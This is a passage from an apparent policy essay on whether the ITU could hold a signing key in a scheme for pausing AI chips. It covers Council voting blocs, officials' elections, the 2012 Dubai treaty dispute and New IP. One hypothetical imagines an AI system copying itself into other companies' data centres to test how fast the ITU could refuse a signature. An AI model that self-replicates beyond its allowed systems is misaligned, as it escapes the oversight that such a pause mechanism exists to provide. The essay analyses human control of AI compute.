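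Iran had also submitted a draft, *Proposal for the Adoption of a New ITU Council Resolution* (2026), which asked for help rebuilding broadcasting and telecommunication networks that, it said, acts of aggression had severely damaged. The draft failed for lack of consensus, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE secures UN telecom condemnation of attack on civilian infrastructure* (2026). Iran's mission in Geneva (2026) rejected the allegations in the Gulf text and complained that resolutions with explicit political elements were uncommon at the ITU. Iran had no seat on the Council, so it couldn't block the consensus against it.

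The Gulf states had a strong case, since the UN Security Council had already condemned the attacks in March. But Iran's request had precedents. The ITU Council had earlier adopted resolutions to help Ukraine and Palestine restore their networks, and ITU (2026) was still reporting on both programmes at the same session. This strongly suggests that a complaint is more likely to succeed when its sponsor has allies on the Council. Councillors would probably also judge a warning about a dangerous AI system partly by who sent it.

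Even this agreement came 62 days after the attacks began. A signer would have faced about nine deadlines in that time. The Council also only had to order reports, and an interim one appeared on 7 October, according to the Council's list of documents (ITU (2026)).

### The Council elected in Doha

On 16 November 2026 the conference elected the Council that will serve from 2027 to 2030. Business News This Week (2026) lists its members by region:

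| Region | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 9 | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, United States |
| Western Europe | 8 | France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
| Eastern Europe and Northern Asia | 5 | Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Tunisia |
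| Asia and Australasia | 13 | Australia, Bahrain, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kuwait, Malaysia, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Thailand, United Arab Emirates |

Africa, Asia and Australasia together have 26 seats, a majority even if all 48 members vote. They rarely act together, since China and Japan are in the same region. The Americas are also divided. In the Shanghai dispute, Cuba backed China's motion to close the debate and Paraguay spoke against it. David Redl, a former American telecommunications official, said in Broadband Breakfast's *International Coalition Building Important Ahead of WRC* (2026) that countries in the Americas "do not necessarily see eye-to-eye".

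Groups still matter because governments often prepare a common position before a meeting. In August 2026, when the Council discussed whether the war made Doha unsafe for the conference, Algeria wrote for the African Group and Sudan for the Arab Group, according to RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026).

Seventeen seats on the new Council belong to the United States, Canada, the eight Western European members, the four eastern members of the European Union, Australia, Japan and South Korea. If they all voted together and no member abstained, they would need eight more votes to reach the 25 needed to win. China has fewer certain allies but has shown it can gather 25 votes.

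Russia has no seat on the Council. It had none in 2025 either, when its delegate spoke as an observer without a vote. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, has no seat either. Taiwan, whose factories produce most of those chips, isn't a member of the ITU. A nuclear power and two places on which the supply of AI hardware depends would therefore have no vote in a Council decision to stop the chips.

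### Two votes of 194

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 large AI machines. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the split is rough. Still, the two countries seem to have about nine-tenths of the computing power that a pause would stop, and they have 2 of the ITU's 194 votes.

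There is a good argument that equal voting makes the ITU more legitimate. An AI catastrophe could harm people in all 194 countries, and most of their governments have no say over how companies train AI systems. Governments without a large AI industry would also gain less by ignoring a warning, so they may judge it more fairly. Votes in proportion to chips would defeat Buterin's aim of limiting everybody equally, because on these figures the United States alone would have a majority. Members also wouldn't have to accept a new principle, because they all agreed to equal votes when they joined.

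The states that own the chips would reply that equal votes would let governments with little AI computing help impose a pause while losing little themselves at first. Such a government could also trade its vote for aid, access to chips, or support in an unrelated dispute. Shanghai is a recent reason for the United States to expect defeat. Where governments pool money, they have often rejected equal votes. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on each country's financial share, and the United States can alone block any decision that needs 85% of the votes.

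The first argument may be morally stronger, but the second better reflects what the United States and China would accept. The United States wouldn't need to win a vote in Geneva, because Congress could decline to require the hardware.

A different voting rule might narrow the gap. The ITU could sign by default and refuse only if two-thirds of the Council, 32 of 48 members, voted to stop. That would protect the chip-owning states from a narrow majority, but it might also prevent a pause in a real emergency, since Shanghai won only 25 votes. Requiring both the United States and China to be among the 32 would reassure them further. But it would also let either country veto any pause by the ITU, so the ITU's key would add little to an agreement between the two.

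### A warning on Monday, a signature due on Sunday

Suppose a national testing institute tells the ITU on a Monday in February that an AI system has begun copying itself into other companies' data centres, and the current authorization expires that Sunday. Suppose too that an earlier conference gave the weekly decision to one of the five candidates and left the ITU's other procedures as they are now.

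The Plenipotentiary Conference could not act, because calling an extraordinary session requires the support of 130 governments. The outcome would depend on whatever default the last conference had chosen.

The Council doesn't normally meet in February, but its chair can call a session if a majority of its members, 25 governments, request one. If they did so by Wednesday and their delegates reached Geneva by Friday, the Council could vote on Saturday, provided nobody won a motion to postpone. The Council would find it harder to act if the earlier conference had given it no mandate. The Convention lets it take provisional steps on urgent questions that the treaties don't cover, but only if a majority of member states agree. The ITU can disregard states that don't reply only in certain listed consultations, which don't include this one, so the Council might need 98 governments to say yes by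 Sunday.

The Secretary-General could decide in the time available more easily than anyone else, though she would also be more alone in the decision. She could convene her committee on Monday afternoon, question the institute's engineers on Tuesday, and still have most of the week to decide. She would probably spend much of that time on the phone with governments and AI companies.

An expert board could meet by video on Wednesday and Friday. If seven members wanted to refuse and five wanted to sign, the board would not have made a valid decision, and the default would again apply.

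Under a fixed rule, staff would check on Sunday whether the condition held. If the rule required warnings from two institutes and only one had issued one, they would sign, even if everyone on staff believed it.

Present procedures favour having the conference adopt a rule and the Secretary-General apply it, with the Council able to correct her afterwards. The Council tried something similar at its extraordinary session of 25 August 2026, where about 30 councillors spoke in favour of keeping the conference in Doha. The Council then authorized the Secretary-General, taking into account the advice of the UN's security department, to move the conference to Geneva in January if holding it in Doha became unsafe or impossible. She didn't need to use the power. But moving the conference would have cost only an extra 1.51 million Swiss francs, far less than a pause would cost. RCC reports that the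 Council also told her to act in close coordination with it. If a signature were due on a Sunday evening, that condition could leave her unsure whether she may refuse before hearing from 48 governments.

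## Electing the officials who would hold the key

If the Secretary-General applied the conference's rule each week, the key would pass from one elected official to the next, usually of a different nationality. A Chinese official held the post from 2015 to 2022 and an American has held it since, so the two countries with the most AI computing have each had a national in charge.

### Terms, limits and removal

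Governments elect five officials at the Plenipotentiary Conference: the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of the three sector offices. Other UN agencies elect only their head, according to ITU. A government may nominate only its own nationals, and the five winners must come from different countries. They normally serve from one conference to the next, and governments may re-elect them only once to the same post.

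This limit dates from 2006. Until then the treaties neither banned nor expressly allowed longer service, according to *Limiting the possibility of elected officials to serve more than two terms*, a note from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body. The limit applies to each post separately, so officials can serve longer by changing posts. Houlin Zhao of China was Deputy for eight years and then Secretary-General for eight more. Doreen Bogdan-Martin ran the development office for four years before becoming Secretary-General, and will have been an elected official for twelve years when her second term ends.

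The Constitution's ban on taking instructions from governments covers the staff as well as the elected officials. Another clause bars them from having any financial interest in a telecommunications enterprise, but it doesn't mention AI developers, so a Secretary-General could perhaps own shares in a company that depended on her signature to keep running. Under a third clause, an elected official's home government should refrain "as far as possible" from recalling that official between conferences. The drafters evidently expected that governments might try to recall officials, and the wording leaves room for it.

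The other members have no obvious way to remove a Secretary-General early. The Convention's article on elections sets out who takes over when a post falls vacant. Under it, part-time members of the Radio Regulations Board lose their seats after missing three meetings in a row, but it has no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General. Governments could try to call an extraordinary conference, but that takes 130 of them. This makes it harder to punish a Secretary-General who defies a powerful government by refusing to sign, but also harder to stop one who refuses for bad reasons.

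### Six elections, four of them with one candidate

The table combines ITU's *PP-14 Elections* (2014) and *Election results* (2022) with reports from Converge Digest (2006), ARRL's *ITU Secretary-General, Deputy Secretary-General Elected today by Plenipotentiary Conference* (2010), IP-Watch (2018) and Infobae's *La estadounidense Bogdan-Martin, reelegida al frente de la UIT* (2026).

| Year | Secretary-General | Votes | Opponent in the deciding ballot |
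|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Hamadoun Touré, Mali | 95 of 155 | Mathias Kurth, Germany (60) |
| 2010 | Hamadoun Touré, Mali | 151 of 157 | None |
| 2014 | Houlin Zhao, China | 152 of 152 | None |
| 2018 | Houlin Zhao, China | 176 of 178 | None |
| 2022 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | 139 of 172 | Rashid Ismailov, Russia (25) |
| 2026 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | 164 of 173 | None |

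The huge majorities in the uncontested years are weak evidence of how much governments liked the winner. Under ITU's *General Rules*, a delegation marks the candidate it supports, a blank paper counts as an abstention, and abstentions don't count towards the majority. So nobody can vote against a sole candidate. If abstentions exceeded half of the votes cast, the conference would postpone the election to a later meeting and disregard abstentions there. A government that objects to a sole candidate has to find a rival at least 28 days before the conference opens.

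### Zhao, Huawei and the Belt and Road

Zhao's time in office gave critics a concrete reason to worry about officials from powerful countries. In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, out of their 5G networks. Reuters reported that Zhao told journalists in Geneva that nobody had proved the accusations against the company and that it should have an equal chance to bid for contracts. He also spoke warmly of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. American critics accused him of using a UN post to promote a Chinese company and Chinese foreign policy. On Huawei, he answered that it was unfair to blacklist a company without evidence, and that customers could accuse it if they later found something wrong.

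An impartial official could have said the same, since it is reasonable to ask for proof before punishing a company, but this was also Beijing's position. The ban on taking instructions doesn't stop an official from agreeing with a government, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether an official is agreeing or obeying. In Huawei's case this had limited consequences, because Zhao's opinion bound nobody and governments that distrusted the company could still exclude it. A Secretary-General who refused to sign would stop the chips everywhere, and governments that distrusted her would have no way around her decision.

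### The 2022 contest between an American and a Russian

Bogdan-Martin was elected to lead the ITU by 139 votes to 25. The ITU's results page lists 172 members as present and voting but gives the required majority as 83, which is just over half of the 164 votes that the two candidates received. The other eight delegations probably cast blank or invalid papers. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) reported that industry officials had expected her to win, but not by so much.

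Both governments had treated the post as important. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, endorsed Bogdan-Martin in her campaign brochure. In a joint statement in June 2021, Russia and China had called for a stronger ITU and better representation for themselves in its governing bodies, as part of their case for more state control over the internet. By the time of the vote, Russia had invaded Ukraine. Observers saw the election as a test of how many countries still sided with Moscow, according to Malaysiakini's *US candidate beats Russian to head UN tech agency*.

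The margin therefore doesn't show how many governments thought Bogdan-Martin was the better manager. Her more than three decades of experience in telecommunications policy must have helped. But a war unrelated to running the ITU probably affected the result too, and an election for an official who would hold a key could be decided by something just as unrelated to AI safety.

### Darwish's victory in 2026

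Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed in Doha, but three men ran to be her deputy: Adel Darwish of Bahrain, Carlos Baigorri of Brazil and Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas. Darwish came last in both ballots on Thursday 12 November, with 55 votes and then 54, but eventually won with 90 of 177 votes.

The rules let Darwish stay in the race. A candidate needs more than half of the votes to win, and anyone who hasn't withdrawn can stand in the first three ballots. Only the top two from the third ballot can stand in the fourth. If the ITU had dropped the last candidate after each ballot, Darwish would have been eliminated after the first. He also wasn't far behind. Since 179 members attended and each candidate received at least 54 votes in the second ballot, neither of his rivals can have had more than 71.

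It is unclear whether he won on the third ballot or the fourth. On the Thursday, Infobae reported that a third ballot would follow the next day. The Arab League's account, in Sada El-Balad's *9 دول عربية تفوز بعضوية مجلس الاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات* (2026), says only that he won after several rounds against the Brazilian and Bahamian candidates.

Either way, the deciding ballot was probably between two candidates. To win against both rivals, Darwish would have had to gain 36 votes overnight while they shared the remaining 87. A withdrawal before the third ballot would explain the jump more easily. So would a fourth ballot, though he would first have had to overtake a rival in the third. Both happened in the 2014 race for Deputy, when one candidate withdrew after the first ballot, another withdrew after the second, and Malcolm Johnson of the United Kingdom won the fourth by 104 votes to 64. The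 ITU could hold that ballot six hours after the third was due to start because a conference may shorten the usual twelve-hour wait.

Darwish needed 89 votes and received 90. If the other 87 all went to a single opponent, two of Darwish's supporters switching to that opponent would have changed the result. The ballot was secret, so nobody outside the delegations can be sure why so many governments moved to Darwish. Some may have preferred him once their first choice looked unlikely to win, and others may have traded their votes.

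The result matters for a key because the Deputy performs the Secretary-General's duties whenever she is absent. The treaties don't specify how long an absence must be. If she were ill or on a long flight when a signature was due, he could be the one to decide whether to sign.

### Whether the official's nationality would matter

Governments describe winning these posts as a national achievement. The US State Department linked Bogdan-Martin's re-election to "America First principles". The Bahraini telecommunications minister said Darwish's victory reflected his country's international standing, according to Sky News Arabia's *بحريني يفوز بمنصب نائب الأمين العام للاتحاد الدولي للاتصالات*. The Arab League called his victory, along with the seats Arab states had won on the Council and Radio Regulations Board, an opportunity to defend Arab interests and priorities. Governments say such things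 whenever a national wins an international job, and none of these statements is an instruction to the official. But they make it harder to persuade a rival government that the official is independent.

An official who only carried out a clear rule would have little room to favor their own country. Everyone could see whether the condition for refusing had been met and whether the signature had appeared, so a breach would be obvious within hours, though it would still take effect. The other signers could make up for a signature that the Secretary-General gave against orders, but not for a refusal, so the ITU would need someone else with access to the key.

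Her nationality would also affect how others interpreted a decision she was entitled to make. Other governments would probably believe an American who refused to sign, because a pause would set her own country back the most. They would be more suspicious of an American who kept signing after a serious warning. A Chinese official might instead draw suspicion for refusing, at least in Washington, where a refusal could look like an attempt to hold back the leading country.

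A government should therefore ask whether it would accept a rival's national holding the key, because sooner or later it would have to. The conference must consider a fair spread of officials among the world's regions, but no rule excludes any country. If chipmakers had built the hardware in time for Zhao's second term, the United States would have depended on a Chinese official for the weekly signature until the end of 2022, and China would have depended on an American one after that.

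### A campaign and a weekly veto

Bogdan-Martin cannot run for Secretary-General again, so from 2027 to 2030 she needn't worry about which governments a decision would offend, unless she wants their support for another job. But she will probably never hold a key, because tamper-resistant chips would be ready in 2032 at the earliest, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. Her successor should be in a first term by then and may want a second.

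Campaigns start early. Brazil nominated Baigorri in a letter dated a year before the vote, according to ITU's *副秘书长职位候选人* (2025). The same letter announced that Brazil would seek re-election to the Council, so it was asking other governments for support in two elections at once. The Arab states spent two years preparing for Doha, according to Sada El-Balad. Perhaps half of the roughly 209 weekly decisions in a Secretary-General's first term would therefore fall during somebody's campaign for the next election.

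A refusal to sign would be the most important thing such an official ever did, and the governments it hurt would remember it when they voted. So the official might keep signing despite a serious but uncertain warning, and hope that another signer refused. In return for votes, candidates could also privately promise never to stop the chips. Such a promise would be hard to detect, because an official who kept it would only be signing as usual.

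The priorities on which candidates now campaign also attract people who want to spread technology, while a signer must occasionally be willing to halt it. Bogdan-Martin's priorities for her second term include connecting the 2 billion people who are still offline and making sure that AI creates opportunities for everyone, according to Business News This Week (2026). These are good aims for the head of a telecommunications agency.

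A single long term would remove the need to campaign for a second one. It would require amending the Convention, which now lets members re-elect an official once.

### The case that elections make the ITU accountable

A defender of the ITU could fairly object that this account makes ordinary democracy sound sinister. Governments vote in secret, and the ITU publishes the totals. A Chinese candidate and an American one have each won by wide margins, and a Russian lost badly even though his government sat on the Council at the time. Thursday's front-runners lost to Darwish, which suggests that no bloc had settled the result in advance. ITU's *Elections* reports that the Council has adopted ethical guidelines for campaigns, and that the ITU invited every candidate for the five posts in 2026 to answer questions. Members could use those interviews to ask how a candidate would apply the rule for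 stopping the chips. A signer chosen by a private foundation or a panel of scientists would probably face much less scrutiny.

This is a good answer to the charge of capture. No government appears to control the ITU's elections, and the two superpowers have held the top post in turn without either leaving. It is less convincing on accountability. In four of the last six elections, members could not have rejected the Secretary-General, and they have no ready way to dismiss one during the four-year term, so an official who misused a key in 2031 might not face a vote until 2034.

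Accountability can also work against a signer's independence. Elections reward officials who please a majority of governments, but the key would be most useful when most governments wanted the chips to keep running. A clear rule would help, because an official could tell an angry government that she had no choice. If the rule left more to her judgment, her prospects of re-election would have more influence on her decision.

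### Handing over the key

Before the conference, the ITU expected the new team to start on 1 January 2027 unless members decided otherwise, but some reports give 15 January. The first date has better support, since Infobae also describes Bogdan-Martin's new mandate as a four-year term ending with 2030. A later start wouldn't leave the posts empty, because officials normally stay until the date the conference sets. If signatures were due on Sundays, the start date would determine who was Deputy for those due on 3 and 10 January.

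An orderly handover would leave enough time to prepare. Members elected the Secretary-General 50 days before 1 January, and a similar gap in 2030 would give the outgoing official time for about seven more signatures. Her successor could learn the procedure and practise it under supervision. Those weeks might also be the best time for a difficult decision, because the official holding the key would no longer face a vote for the post.

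A sudden vacancy would be harder to manage. If the Secretary-General died or resigned, the Deputy would succeed her immediately and serve until the date set by the next conference, so he would need working access to the key from his first day as Deputy. The Council would appoint a new Deputy only if the vacancy arose more than 180 days before the next conference was due. Otherwise the Deputy's post could stay empty for about half a year.

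If both posts fell vacant together, the longest-serving director would do the Secretary-General's work for up to 90 days while the Council appointed a replacement. From January 2027 that would be Seizo Onoe, the only one of the three directors re-elected in Doha. Governments chose him to run the technical standards office, but he could have to make about a dozen weekly decisions.

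## What disputes over the internet show about trust in the ITU

Nobody seems to have asked governments whether they would let the ITU hold a key to AI chips. But governments have argued for years about giving it more say over the internet, and that dispute is probably the closest comparison. Private companies run most of both technologies, American firms lead in both, and many governments feel they have too little influence over either.

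Bodies outside the ITU write the internet's main rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a group of engineers that anyone may join, develops its core technical standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates domain names and the supply of numerical addresses. Governments take part in this work alongside companies, engineers and civil society, an arrangement called the multistakeholder model. Russia, China and many developing countries want governments to have a larger role, preferably through the ITU, where each has a vote.

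### The Dubai conference of 2012

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai at the World Conference on International Telecommunications to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. The existing text dated from 1988 and didn't mention the internet. International traffic was then mostly telephone calls, and national telephone companies paid each other to carry them. Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's Secretary-General at the time of the conference, had promised that it would make decisions by consensus rather than by vote.

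A group led by Russia made the most ambitious proposal, shelved it, and then brought it back in the second week. The Moscow Times' *Russia Resubmits Internet Control Proposal* (2012) named the other sponsors as China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan, Bahrain, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates. They wanted countries to be able to block some internet locations, take control of address allocation, and track and direct traffic. Their definition of spam might have covered almost any email.

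The proposal had no chance of consensus, so the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the Emirati telecommunications regulator, sought a compromise that kept the internet out of the treaty's articles and put it in a resolution. At about half past one in the morning on 13 December, he asked delegates to raise their nameplates so he could gauge opinion. He saw a majority for the resolution and treated it as adopted. Spain's delegate asked whether this had been a vote, and the chair said it hadn't.

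That evening, Iran called for a real vote on a sentence that African governments wanted in the preamble. It recognised member states' right of access to international telecommunication services, which mattered to countries under sanctions, such as Sudan. The sentence passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then said it would not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others took similar positions.

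The final text was much weaker than the Russian proposal:

| Subject | What the Russian-led group wanted | What the conference adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | States could take control of allocation | No provision |
| Blocking and directing traffic | States could do both | No provision |
| Spam | A very broad definition | States should try to prevent unsolicited bulk messages |
| Governments' role in the internet | New powers in the treaty itself | A non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role |

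The treaty also committed states to try to keep international networks secure, and it stated that it did not deal with the content of telecommunications. Critics replied that governments can't filter spam without inspecting messages, and that an authoritarian government could cite the clauses on spam and security to justify censorship. This worry was reasonable, but such governments were already censoring the internet without the treaty. The United States objected more broadly that the treaty should not deal with internet governance at all, so softer wording would not have been enough.

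By the usual count, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so on 14 December, and 55 did not. Some of the 55 said only that they had to consult their capitals first, so the common description of them all as refusals slightly overstates the opposition. The 89 were fewer than half of the ITU's 193 members at the time. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea signed along with Russia and China, while India and Kenya held back with the United States, Japan and the European Union, so the split was not simply between democracies and autocracies.

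The way the conference reached its decisions may have damaged trust in the ITU as much as the text did. Delegates had expected consensus, but the conference settled a disputed question by a show of nameplates in the middle of the night. If a similar conference wrote the instructions for a key, a government with a large AI industry would have to worry about losing control of them in the same way.

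### Two versions of one treaty

The 2012 version took effect on 1 January 2015 among the states that had accepted it. Because the ITU treats long silence as consent, most of the 89 signatories had presumably become bound by 2018. The United States and the European Union's members are still bound by the 1988 version. When a state bound by the 2012 version deals with one that never accepted it, the 1988 version generally applies, because it is the only one both have accepted.

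Governments have been discussing what to do about this ever since. Three successive expert groups held 16 meetings between 2017 and January 2026, and the last of them ended without agreement on the next step, according to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). The group's members couldn't agree on whether anyone uses the treaty. Some surveyed the telephone companies in their region and found none that relied on it, while others did the same and found that companies cite it in contracts. Some saw no practical problem in having two versions, but others thought this harmed the ITU's image and wanted a single text for everyone, as with the Radio Regulations.

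Telecommunications can tolerate two versions of the treaty because companies can settle most matters by contract. A similar split would do more harm to a chip treaty, since states outside it could keep making and selling chips that need no signature. The scheme would lose little if only small importers of chips stayed out, but those that stayed out in Dubai included the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all matter to the supply of AI hardware.

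Some members of the expert group said that a revised treaty should cover AI, among other subjects, and others answered that a treaty is too inflexible for technology that changes so quickly. One participant, identified in the ITU's report only as Hill, suggested a clause requiring states to ensure that AI systems never have full autonomous control of critical systems in the international network. Hill also sent the group's last meeting a paper, "Call for AI Red Lines". The group adopted neither idea as a common position. The clause was also far narrower than a power over AI chips, because it concerned only AI used to run telecommunication networks.

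### New IP

A second dispute began in September 2019, when Huawei, Chinese state-owned telephone companies and China's industry ministry proposed a network design called "New IP" to ITU-T. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules networks use to address and forward packets, the small blocks into which computers divide data. The group argued that IP would not meet the needs of future uses such as holographic calls, remote surgery and factory control, and asked ITU-T to start work on a successor.

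An ordinary packet carries a source address and a destination address of fixed length, and networks forward it as well as they can, without promising when it will arrive. New IP would have changed this in several ways:

- Addresses could vary in length, so that a tiny sensor could use a short one. They could also identify things other than a location in the network, such as a service or a piece of content.
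- A packet could carry a "contract", an instruction to the equipment along its route. A surgeon's command to a robot might require delivery within a few milliseconds, for example.
- A congested network could drop the less important parts of a packet, such as fine detail in an image, and deliver the rest.
- The design would link different kinds of network, including satellite and industrial ones, and build in checks on who had sent a packet.

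The IETF answered in 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols couldn't meet these needs. Its engineers were already working on guaranteed delivery times, and could add such features without replacing everything else. It warned that a wholesale replacement, designed from the top down, would leave groups of equipment unable to communicate easily with the rest of the internet.

Western governments worried more about control. Checks on the sender could tie every packet to a registered person or device, and critics claimed the design would let a central authority cut off a particular address. Some developing countries adopt ITU-T's standards as national policy, so a Recommendation could have created a market for Chinese equipment and perhaps spread a Chinese approach to the internet.

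Huawei replied that New IP was technical research, open to engineers from any country, and that it had built no means of control into the design. This reply is hard to judge fully because the proposal was a sketch, not a finished protocol, and much would have depended on who ran the identity checks. The engineering objection was stronger because it didn't depend on guessing China's motives. If existing standards bodies could add the useful features one at a time, there was little reason to risk starting again.

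ITU-T's members never reached the consensus they needed to develop New IP, and the proposal stalled, although some of its ideas came back under other names. In one respect the ITU's procedures worked, because a powerful member and its largest equipment maker couldn't push a standard through over strong objections. The episode is less encouraging for the ITU as a signer, because critics attacked New IP partly because they suspected it of containing an off-switch, and Buterin's scheme is openly an off-switch. His signature is all-or-nothing, so nobody could use it against a dissident or a single company. But a government that feared a hidden off-switch in New IP would still need a lot of persuading to accept his scheme.

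### The argument in 2026

Russia has kept pressing for a larger role for the ITU, mainly in the Council's working group on internet policy, which companies can't attend. Governments last considered opening the group to the ITU's non-state members at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest and decided against it, according to USCIB (2022), an American business association. A chipmaker that joined the ITU would therefore have no seat in the group that deals with the ITU's most disputed technology policy, and governments might well set up a group on AI chips that also excludes companies.

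In a paper for the group's meeting in September 2025, the Russian Federation complained that internet management was "in a legal vacuum" and suggested a questionnaire to gather states' views. It sent another paper in December. According to RCC (2026), the working group considered the Russian ideas in January 2026 and took note of them along with everyone else's. In diplomatic language, this means that it did not agree to any of them.

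Russia then took its complaint to the Council itself in its *Proposal to Improve the Work of the Council Working Group* (2026), which expressed "deep disappointment" that the group had made no recommendations for a long time. The paper called the ITU the best forum for discussing the rights and duties of states on the internet, and asked for guidance to developers on designing secure protocols. It also listed "unchecked encryption" among the misuses of the internet that the ITU should consider, which will have confirmed the fears of people who suspect Russia of wanting more surveillance. It presented both New IP and a protocol called QUIC as alternatives to the internet's ageing protocols. QUIC is an odd choice for Russia, because it is an IETF standard that runs on top of the existing Internet Protocol, which suggests that the IETF's engineers can modernise the internet without the ITU.

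Russia wants principles that would prevent a state from interfering with another state's internet or "unilaterally establishing rules and regulations for the global network". If the United States required the chip hardware by its own law, Russia would have good reason to see that as a unilateral rule of this kind, even if the ITU held one of the keys.

Russia isn't alone in this dispute, and its absence from the Council doesn't end the pressure. Ten African, Arab and Asian countries, including Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, South Africa and Malaysia, submitted three papers between them for the Council's 2026 session, according to ITU's list. Two were about making the internet group more effective and one was about revising the treaty. All ten countries won seats on the new Council in Doha. They don't necessarily share Russia's aims, and some may just want the internet group to produce something.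 At the UN's review of internet policy in December 2025, the G77 (a large group of developing countries) and China complained that the outcome gave governments no enhanced role, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*. They still accepted the text, as did the United States, which had many reservations of its own.

#### Calls for another treaty conference

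The RCC wants to reopen the regulations at a new world conference, and has suggested that the country hosting ITU-T's assembly in 2028 could invite governments to one. In a statement annexed to the expert group's report, it argues that states with no interest in the treaty shouldn't prevent the majority from improving it. States that preferred the 1988 text could keep it. The RCC also accuses some countries of writing closed technology treaties among themselves while blocking any similar work at the ITU.

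That complaint is partly fair. A developing country outside those agreements may have no other place to negotiate rules for technology it must buy from abroad. But the RCC's solution would deliberately repeat the result of Dubai, in which one group of states moved ahead and the other stayed where it was. That could work for a treaty on roaming charges, but a pause in AI that applied only to willing states would leave out any large developers that were unwilling.

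The United States has held that there is nothing to negotiate. According to ITU's record, it submitted changes to the draft report for the expert group's September 2025 meeting so that the report would reflect "the continued lack of consensus". European governments are also cautious. In June, ministers approved a common position for Doha, set out in the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026), which begins by defending the multistakeholder model.

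The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the open internet and is a non-state member of the ITU, gave the most detailed objections before Doha. It opposed a new treaty conference because it could revive the split of 2012 and lead to treaty rules on matters that engineers handle better. It opposed a larger role for the Council's internet group because this would move public policy into a process for governments only. It also opposed giving the ITU control over routing and addresses, and making governments decide who pays for internet traffic. The Internet Society has an interest in the outcome because it is part of the system it defends, but the 2012 split gives it good reason to fear another.

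It took a milder position on AI, supporting ITU studies of AI as long as they stayed within the ITU's technical remit and didn't duplicate work elsewhere. A weekly decision on whether AI chips may run would fall well outside that remit.

#### What Doha decided

On 7 November, two days before the conference opened and 19 days after the deadline for proposals, African governments proposed an amendment to Resolution 146, which governs the review of the regulations. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* stressed that the amendment concerned the review process and would not itself change how anyone runs the internet. Other governments wanted to end the review.

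The public record doesn't yet show who won. The conference closed on 27 November, and 158 of the 179 states present signed its Final Acts, which contain its decisions. But the ITU's closing announcement didn't explain how governments had settled the proposals on the internet and the treaty, and only authorised users could open the provisional Final Acts, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported the next day. The 21 missing signatures aren't in themselves evidence of a new revolt, because a delegation may leave without signing for reasons such as missing paperwork.

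The ITU will probably publish the final text eventually, so this may be a delay rather than secrecy. Such delays would still be bad practice for a signer. If the Doha conference had changed the conditions for withholding a signature, companies running thousands of chips couldn't have read the new conditions when it ended. A resolution on a key should require the ITU to publish the rule in full before it takes effect.

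### How much of this carries over to AI chips

The internet disputes suggest that the ITU can adopt rules for a technology but can't bind the states that host most of it. In 2012 those states lost a vote and declined to sign the resulting treaty, and the internet kept working as before. The United States has an even stronger position in AI computing, so it too could decline to require the hardware.

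Leaving also did governments little harm in 2012, because the old treaty stayed in force and nobody's network stopped. A government whose chips already needed the signature could not leave so safely, so it would probably be more careful about joining than governments were in Dubai.

The comparison is imperfect because the 2012 text was milder than its critics claimed, so the refusals to sign may reflect the politics of that month more than a settled judgment of the ITU. Many American politicians and companies had campaigned against a "UN takeover" of the internet, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance were still six months away. But if the United States wouldn't sign a treaty that asked states to try to reduce spam, it seems unlikely to accept a body that could switch off its data centres. In 2012 it mainly feared a precedent for government control, and a chip key would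 be a much larger precedent.

It would also be unfair to blame the ITU's staff for proposals they didn't write. Member states wrote the Russian-led text in 2012, and Chinese organisations wrote New IP. Touré wanted consensus and didn't get it. This defence of the officials matters if one of them is to apply a fixed rule every week, but it doesn't apply to the conference, which would write that rule and could change it. So a government can believe the Secretary-General is honest and still fear what 194 governments might tell her to do.

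The best reason to doubt the comparison is that AI computing has no equivalent of the IETF or ICANN. In the internet disputes, opponents of the ITU could point to bodies that already did the work well and had the support of thousands of engineers. There is no working multistakeholder system for authorizing AI chips that the ITU could displace, so the Internet Society's strongest argument, that the ITU should leave alone what others already do better, would have little force here.

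Companies already decide who can buy AI chips, however, and the American government decides where they may be exported. The ITU would therefore face a government defending a strategic advantage and companies defending their sales. They might fight harder than the engineers who defended the open internet, and with much more money.

All these disputes also took place in ordinary times, when the internet worked and a failed conference did little harm, so they can't show how governments would behave after an AI system had caused a disaster. Fear might make the United States accept a veto it would reject today. But the United States might equally prefer an agreement with China and a few allies, which it could negotiate without asking the ITU's other members.

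The three-of-three rule doesn't make this distrust less of a problem. The United States and its allies have mostly feared that governments would use the ITU to restrict a technology they want to keep running. If the ITU refused to sign, the other two signers couldn't overrule it, however much Washington trusted them.

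## What the AI for Good programme shows about the ITU's authority over AI

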